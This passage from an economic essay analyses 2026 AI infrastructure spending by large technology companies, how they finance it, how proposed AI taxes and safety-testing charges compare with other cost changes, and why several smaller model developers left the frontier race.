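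Spending still reduced Alphabet's profits, but with a delay, because the company deducts the cost of a server over six years. About 65 percent of its spending on computing infrastructure in the quarter, or roughly $33 billion, went on servers and networking equipment. That will reduce operating profit by about $1.4 billion a quarter for the next six years. Four such quarters of buying would reduce it by $5.6 billion a quarter, about 14 percent of current operating profit, unless the equipment brings in new revenue. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst whom Wheatley quotes, expected the pressure to grow as these deductions accumulate.

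On 21 October, Meta raised the lower end of its spending plan and reported that operating profit had fallen by 37 percent to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026), yet its shares rose by as much as 7 percent. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) attributes the fall in profit to an $18 billion legal settlement, and Meta's revenue was higher than investors had expected. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading on 29 October even though its cloud revenue had grown by 39 percent, the fastest rate in nearly five years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that investors worried about its retail business as well as a free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. All three companies were spending record amounts, so spending alone doesn't explain why Meta's shares rose and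 the other two companies' shares fell.

#### The sell-off of 5 November

A week later the worry spread to the whole market. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), mentions three worries: how companies would finance their spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Chip makers' shares fell most. An index of them lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St.

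In July Masoni described fund managers who were selling shares in chip makers and buying shares in the companies that purchase the chips, because they expected capital expenditure to slow. Both groups of shares later fell. If investors had only come to believe that the spending would stop, the buyers' shares would have risen, since those companies would have kept their cash. Most likely, investors lowered their estimate of what AI would earn for anybody, while higher borrowing costs made future earnings worth less.

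In the contest models, the sell-off therefore corresponds mostly to a fall in V, the prize, rather than a rise in costs. A smaller prize should reduce spending in proportion, but only if the people who decide on spending agree with investors that the prize has shrunk, or need investors' money.

#### Plans for 2027

None of the four companies announced a cut. Alphabet kept its 2026 plan and said that capital expenditure would increase significantly in 2027. Wheatley reports a 2027 figure of more than $300 billion, 50% more than in 2026, but the part of the earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes contains no number. Microsoft expected its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher memory and storage prices and deliveries that had slipped from 2026, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. On the day that Alphabet's shares fell sharply, Amazon's chief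 executive, Andy Jassy, kept the company's $220 billion plan, promised meaningfully more spending in 2027 and said, "We can fund this plan."

Executives at Alphabet and Microsoft spoke before the market reacted, and all four companies spoke before 5 November. The companies will next update their plans when they report results in early 2027. But Alphabet's shares had already dropped after it raised its plan in July, and three months later it hadn't lowered the plan.

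Forecasters differ on how fast spending will grow. In July the bank UBS expected these companies to spend $673 billion in 2026, about $840 billion in 2027 (up 25 percent) and about $890 billion in 2028 (up 6 percent). The October plans for 2026 exceeded the UBS figure by about 8 percent. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. If UBS is right about 2028, growth would slow sharply that year even without a tax.

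Companies also differ in how quickly they could change course. Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which included energy and goods for resale as well as computing equipment, and to another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Part of its spending in 2027 will therefore come from contracts it signed when its shares were higher. Microsoft claims more flexibility. About three-quarters of its capital expenditure goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, and Hood told investors in July that the company could slow those purchases if demand changed. If she is right, Microsoft's decision to keep buying in October is better evidence of what it wants than Alphabet's is.

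### Why a lower share price costs these companies little

A $500 billion fall in market value doesn't reduce Alphabet's cash, but if the company sells new shares, it must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. To raise $45 billion, Alphabet would have had to sell new shares amounting to about 1.2 percent of the company before the fall and 1.3 percent after it.

The Straits Times reports that Meta was planning to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting stock, which would protect Mark Zuckerberg's control. Investors could still refuse to buy it or demand a lower price.

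Lenders matter more, because the companies can no longer pay for everything themselves. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months. From January to September, Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion, less than the $132 billion it spent on capital expenditure, according to *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026). Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026).

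Bond buyers were becoming choosier. In February investors offered to buy nearly five times as many of the big technology companies' bonds as were for sale. By July they offered to buy less than twice as many, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo that Masoni cites. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that stress in one area was more likely to spread. For example, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, which is also a major customer for its computing capacity. If Anthropic ran short of money, Alphabet would lose both sales and the value of its stake.

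#### Interest rates as a tax

Higher interest rates affect a borrower much like a tax on chips. Suppose a company borrows $40,000 to buy a chip and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years. Each instalment is $9,239 at 5 percent interest and $9,756 at 7 percent, an increase of 5.6 percent. The same rise in rates adds 21 percent to the yearly payments on a data centre building paid off over 25 years. If three-quarters of the borrowed money goes on chips and the rest on buildings, total yearly payments rise by 7 percent.

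Alphabet could easily pay higher interest. One more percentage point on all of its long-term debt would cost $1.25 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its operating profit at the current pace. Lenders would have a much stronger effect if they stopped lending. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could cause financing to dry up suddenly and turn the boom into a long slump. A company that wants to borrow another $50 billion and can't faces a budget constraint and has to buy less, however large it thinks the prize is.

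Even then, the most profitable companies could spend what they earn. At the pace of the first nine months, Alphabet's operations would bring in about $170 billion a year. If it couldn't borrow, that money would cover most of its planned spending for 2026, but little more than half of a $300 billion plan for 2027. So lenders could prevent much of the growth in spending without reducing spending far below its present level.

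### Companies that need outside money

OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the strongest AI models but have no search engine or shopping site to pay for them. Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, has an older software business that earns too little to pay for its data centres.

| | Recent results | Outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Operating profit of $40.6 billion, July to September 2026 | Over $100 billion of new long-term debt in a year |
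| Microsoft | Free cash flow of $18.6 billion, July to September 2026 | Uses leases; had not yet sold bonds for this purpose |
| Oracle | Free cash flow of −$5.4 billion | $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of shares in its 2026 financial year |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, July to September 2026 | Depends on investors |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of nearly twice that in 2025 | Depends on investors; preparing to sell shares to the public |

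OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year, but it spent about $2.09 for each dollar that came in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A $70 billion figure had circulated in September, but Axios reported in October that someone had raised it by counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

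Anthropic's revenue was growing faster. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that it was running at more than $65 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, and that the company had told investors to expect some profitable quarters. Anthropic is therefore less dependent on outside money than its 2025 results suggest. But it was also taking on obligations like those of cloud companies. Its prospectus, which Klein quotes, describes plans for its own data centres and calls its existing commitments substantial.

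The same price increase therefore affects the two kinds of company very differently. Microsoft's extra $25 billion was about 13 percent of its operating cash flow at the early 2026 rate. OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to computing and the price of computing rose by 15 percent, its costs would rise by $2.1 billion a quarter and its loss by 19 percent. It would have to raise another $8.4 billion a year from investors, increase its prices or buy less computing.

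A fall in valuation also hurts OpenAI more than Alphabet. A developer valued at $500 billion that needs $45 billion a year to cover its losses would have to sell 8 percent of itself each year. If investors halved its valuation, it would have to sell 15 percent a year, and after three years the existing owners would hold 61 percent of the company instead of 77 percent. New investors also have to believe that their share of the prize will repay them.

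Peck reports that more investors were beginning to doubt that the spending on AI would pay off. Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found that the six largest data centre builders had spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they had earned from AI. Chips lose much of their value within about five years, so the revenue has to come soon. Cummings still expected trillions of dollars of profits eventually, though he wasn't sure who would earn them. An investor could agree with him on both points and still refuse to fund any one company in the race.

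Financial trouble at the developers would also hurt the richer companies, which rent them much of their computing capacity. The value of Microsoft's signed contracts had risen by 99 percent in a year, or by 26 percent excluding OpenAI's. If one developer could no longer pay, Microsoft could rent the chips to someone else, and during a shortage it would lose little. It would lose much more if several developers failed together.

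### Proposed charges beside the costs companies have absorbed

The table compares proposed taxes and rules with the changes in costs that companies faced in 2026. The entries measure costs on different bases, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

| Change | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Higher component prices at Microsoft in 2026 | 15% of capital expenditure |
| Interest rates rising from 5 to 7 percent (example) | 7% of the yearly cost of chips and buildings |
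| Salinas's tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour | 0.5% of the cost of renting a chip |
| Casar's tax, at 3 percent of AI revenue | 1.4% of OpenAI's costs |
| Safety testing and reporting | about 1% of the cost of a very large training run |
| A 25 percent tax on chips, if buyers paid all of it | 19% of Microsoft's capital expenditure |

Microsoft's extra component costs were about 14 times the $1.76 billion a year that Salinas expects her tax to raise from all the country's large data centres. The 3 percent tax on revenue would cost OpenAI about $300 million a quarter and increase its loss by less than 3 percent, although Casar's bill would raise the rate as unemployment rose. Bills like these are unlikely to visibly change the plans of the four largest companies.

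A small effect would also be hard to detect in companies whose spending rises by 84 percent in a year. If a charge raised costs by 1.4 percent and companies bought 1.4 percent less computing, the shortfall would equal about four days of the industry's growth at 3.3-fold a year. The 25 percent tax on chips would be a larger charge, adding somewhat more to Microsoft's costs than the higher component prices did. Microsoft absorbed those prices while its revenue was growing and customers were waiting for capacity. In a slump, the tax would come on top of falling revenue and wary lenders.

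Unlike a tax, a rise in component prices also tends to correct itself. When memory is expensive, its makers earn more, and Klein reports that suppliers were already investing more in response to the shortage. New factories should eventually bring prices down. A tax does not fund new factories, so it would still raise the cost of each chip after the shortage ended.

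## Smaller developers: who leaves and why

Between March 2024 and April 2025, six companies that had trained their own general-purpose AI models stopped trying to match the strongest ones. All six were *smaller developers*, companies that train such models with far less capital than the largest developers. Their costs rose because keeping up with richer rivals took more and more chips, not because a government taxed them. Their departures are the nearest thing to a test of how rising costs affect a company with little money, but most of them also had few paying customers, so it is hard to tell how much the rising costs contributed.

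### What the six companies said about cost

Developers first *pre-train* a model on enormous amounts of text, which is expensive, and then adapt it to particular uses in *post-training*. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, gave up pre-training in 2024. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that competing had become "insanely expensive" and that leading models were hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget" (Lazzaro, *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*, 2024). The company had raised $150 million the year before. Perella also said that staff were split between those who wanted to train the best possible models and those who saw the consumer product taking off, according to EM360Tech. Two months earlier, when its founders left for Google, the company had given a different reason, saying that many more pre-trained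 models were now available, so it could rely more on other companies' models (statement quoted in Willison, 2024).

Adept, which was building software to do office tasks, raised $350 million in 2023. In June 2024 its chief executive and four other founders left for Amazon. Adept said its old plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to GeekWire. Fortune (2024) reported that Adept had also struggled to win major customers and that two other founders had left in 2022 to start a rival.

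Like Perella, Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German company Aleph Alpha, openly admitted the problem. "We can't race to spend money with OpenAI," he said in November 2024, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. But *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that people close to the company blamed slow decisions, and German newspapers had reported product delays and the loss of senior staff. Aleph Alpha had forecast sales of €5.9 million for 2023 and made less than €1 million. It also had much less to spend than its announced funding of more than $500 million suggested, because only €110 million was equity. Another €300 million was a research grant spread over ten years, and the rest was revenue guarantees.

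Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Beijing company 01.AI, changed his mind within three months. In October 2024 he said that "financing and chips will not be a problem" for China's six main start-ups if they had talent and determination (TMTPost, 2024). In January 2025 he announced that 01.AI would stop pre-training models with a trillion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned (TechNode, 2025). He told 36Kr that buying more chips to train large models "isn't the way forward for survival" (published in English by KrASIA). He also argued that companies should stop pre-training once their results were no better than those of open-source models (Longport).

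There is less evidence that cost drove out the other two companies. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that two of the company's three founders were leaving for Microsoft. It presents the change as a chance to sell custom models to businesses and does not mention cost. One of the two, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier said that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Five months after the announcement, the company limited free use of its chatbot, Pi, and its new chief executive expected this to cut chip use considerably, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). Running costs therefore mattered, but that doesn't show that they made the founders leave.

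The Beijing startup Baichuan turned to medicine in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) attributes this to competition after another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a capable low-cost model. Baichuan had trained its first medical model from scratch, but it built the second, *Baichuan-M2*, on a model that Alibaba gives away.

Founders have a reason to blame cost, since it is less embarrassing than a lack of customers. The two are also hard to separate, because a company with large revenues could have paid for the chips. The cases of Character.AI, 01.AI and Baichuan suggest a third cause, that somebody else's model had become good enough and cheap enough to use instead. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million training a model that will earn it $150 million more than the best free one. If a better free model cuts that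 advantage to $60 million, the company should drop the plan, even though its costs haven't changed.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two years after it gave up training its own leading models. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. The monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

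| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10.0 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue in any month, from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss in August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even the developer's best month's revenue would have covered little more than half of its 2026 bill for computing and staff. With free computing, it would still have lost $1 million to $2 million a month.

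Families also sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from its open-ended chats, partly because of inquiries from regulators (Fortune, 2025). But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, interprets the filings as showing that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, and the table supports this.

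The lawsuits can't be why Character.AI stopped training models either, since the first widely reported one came in October 2024, after the company had decided to stop. They do show how liability affects a company with few assets, which may never pay full damages but has to pay its lawyers whether it wins or loses. That expense resembles a fixed charge.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million. Together those sums would cover about six months of Character.AI's losses.

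### How others kept going with less money

Mistral in Paris and Moonshot in Beijing kept training large models despite the same rising costs. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model that anyone could download. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best closed models.

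Moonshot and DeepSeek have both saved computing with a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them for each token, so training it takes roughly a thirtieth of the computing needed to train a model that uses all of them on the same text. DeepSeek said that the final training run of its V3 model, which has a similar design, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. If the final run accounts for only a tenth of research computing, as the essay on slowing AI progress estimates, the whole effort would have cost nearer $56 million, still far less than the funding Aleph Alpha had announced.

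A follower gives up little revenue by giving its model away, because few customers would pay full price for a second-best model. Free release also attracts customers who want to run AI on their own machines and keep their data there. But other companies can then sell access to the same model without having paid to train it, so free release works best for a company with another source of income.

Mistral's money came mainly from investors. A month after Aleph Alpha announced its larger round, Mistral raised €385 million, and Bergen notes that it relied on technology giants for cash and computing. In September 2026 it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Alibaba bought about a third of Moonshot in 2024.

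Cohere, a Canadian company that makes models for businesses and governments, depends more on backers with a political or strategic purpose. Fortune (2026) describes a wave of "sovereign AI" projects, in which countries try to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million when Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September, and Schwarz's cloud business will supply computing. A consortium supported by the Canadian government may invest another $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026).

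Such a backer benefits even if the company never wins the race. In the earlier example, a $1 billion fixed charge left a small company about $0.6 billion short of what its investors required, so they refused to fund it. A government that thought a domestic supplier was worth $1 billion to the country could cover the shortfall.

A narrower market also helps. Cohere sells to companies and avoids the mass market, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), and CFi.CN puts its annual recurring revenue at $240 million. But a narrow market isn't enough by itself. Aleph Alpha did 90 to 95 percent of its business in Germany and still missed its targets. Part of the Aleph Alpha system adopted by the state government of Baden-Württemberg ran on a model from Mistral. Aleph Alpha still makes models, and in autumn 2026 it released one called Kolibri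 for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### Which cost would push out the next company

The earlier models predict that fixed charges hurt small companies most and that a tax at the same rate for everyone leaves their odds unchanged. The table applies the $25 million that Alexander allowed for safety testing, and a 25 percent tax on computing, to companies of four sizes. It assumes that two-thirds of OpenAI's costs are for computing and that no company changes what it buys.

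| | Yearly revenue | Testing charge, as a share of revenue | Tax on computing, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI, 2024 | $14 million | 180% | not known |
| Character.AI, at its best month's pace | $64 million | 39% | 47% |
| Cohere, 2026 | $240 million | 10% | not known |
| OpenAI, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 0.06% | 35% |

Relative to revenue, the testing charge would be more than 600 times as large for Character.AI as for OpenAI, while the tax on computing would be a similar burden for both. A fixed charge would therefore push out a company with revenue in the tens of millions and no wealthy backer. Most such companies have already left the race, and the bills that Alexander discusses exempt them. Cohere would pay the $25 million charge out of at least €500 million in new funding, and for Mistral the charge would be less than 1 percent of the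 €3 billion it raised in September.

A percentage tax does more harm to smaller developers than it does in the contest models, where rivals also buy fewer chips. It doesn't make the free model that Alibaba or Moonshot released last month any worse, because that model is already trained. Suppose a company's own model costs $100 million, including $80 million for chips, and will earn $110 million more than the best free one. A 25 percent tax on chips raises the cost to $120 million, so the company switches to the free model. If the tax applies only in America or Europe, new Chinese models will keep improving untaxed, and more companies in the taxed region will switch. A company that switches survives, as Baichuan did, but one fewer organisation can train a large model by itself.

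For the companies still training models, though, the greatest danger is probably that investors or patrons stop funding them. A 25 percent tax would have added about $1.75 million a month to Character.AI's computing bill in 2026, equal to roughly a fifth of its existing losses.

Investors may also worry less about failure, and so tolerate a higher fee, if they expect a rescue. According to Semafor, Adept's founders arranged for its backers to be repaid with money from Amazon. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counts at least six deals since early 2024 in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology. American regulators have looked into the Inflection and Adept deals, and blocking such deals would discourage new entrants much as a fee does.

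### Where the people and the chips went

| Company | Where its people went |
|---|---|
| Inflection | Two of three founders and other key researchers to Microsoft |
| Adept | Five founders and other staff to Amazon; about 20 of roughly 100 employees stayed |
| Character.AI | Both founders and about 30 researchers to Google |
| 01.AI | Some of its training staff to a laboratory that Alibaba leads |
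| Aleph Alpha | Merging into Cohere |
| Baichuan | No comparable transfer reported |

Sources told Yicai Global that Alibaba had agreed on a price for a team of about 60 at 01.AI (*Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). Lee denied any sale but confirmed that some staff had joined the joint laboratory.

Several of these people went on to lead AI work at the largest companies. Karén Simonyan of Inflection became chief scientist of Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon through a similar deal with the robotics start-up Covariant, took charge of Amazon's frontier model research, according to Fortune (2025). Google's deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. That would be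 about $84 million for each of the 32 or so people if it had all been for them, but the deal also included a licence.

Much less is known about the chips. Character.AI rented its computing, so whatever it gave up went back to cloud companies that could rent it to others. The amounts were also small. Character.AI's $7 million a month in 2026 was about a ten-thousandth of the combined monthly capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft that summer.

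### Whether these exits slow the race

When a small developer leaves a race, the large ones may feel no less pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, a race between two companies takes almost ten months longer than one between three, but all the companies are the same size. Suppose instead that four large companies with unlimited money compete for $1,000 billion in a Tullock contest, alongside a fifth that can spend only $5 billion. Each large company spends $186.7 billion while the small one takes part and $187.5 billion after it leaves.

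Lazzaro argued the opposite in 2024, saying that the deals thinned out the market and strengthened the largest companies. The movement of staff supports this. A small developer lost its leaders, and Microsoft, which has vastly more money, started training frontier models with their help. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for its best models, but in November 2025 Suleyman said it was now free to pursue superintelligence itself while still working with OpenAI. He expected Microsoft to take several years to get fully onto that path, so the effect on when superintelligence arrives may still be to come. The effect may also be modest, since Microsoft could have hired other researchers.

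The number of strong competitors has fallen less than people expected. In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would dominate in China and that the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). He left out Meta, which reached the frontier in October 2026, and Moonshot, which had the best downloadable model two months later.

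However, counting companies understates how concentrated the industry is. Alibaba has its own leading models and owns a large part of Moonshot, and the 01.AI staff who still work on the largest models do so in Alibaba's laboratory. Anyone who fears a monopoly has reason to worry about a fixed charge that removes the last independent developers, even if it doesn't change when the leaders finish.
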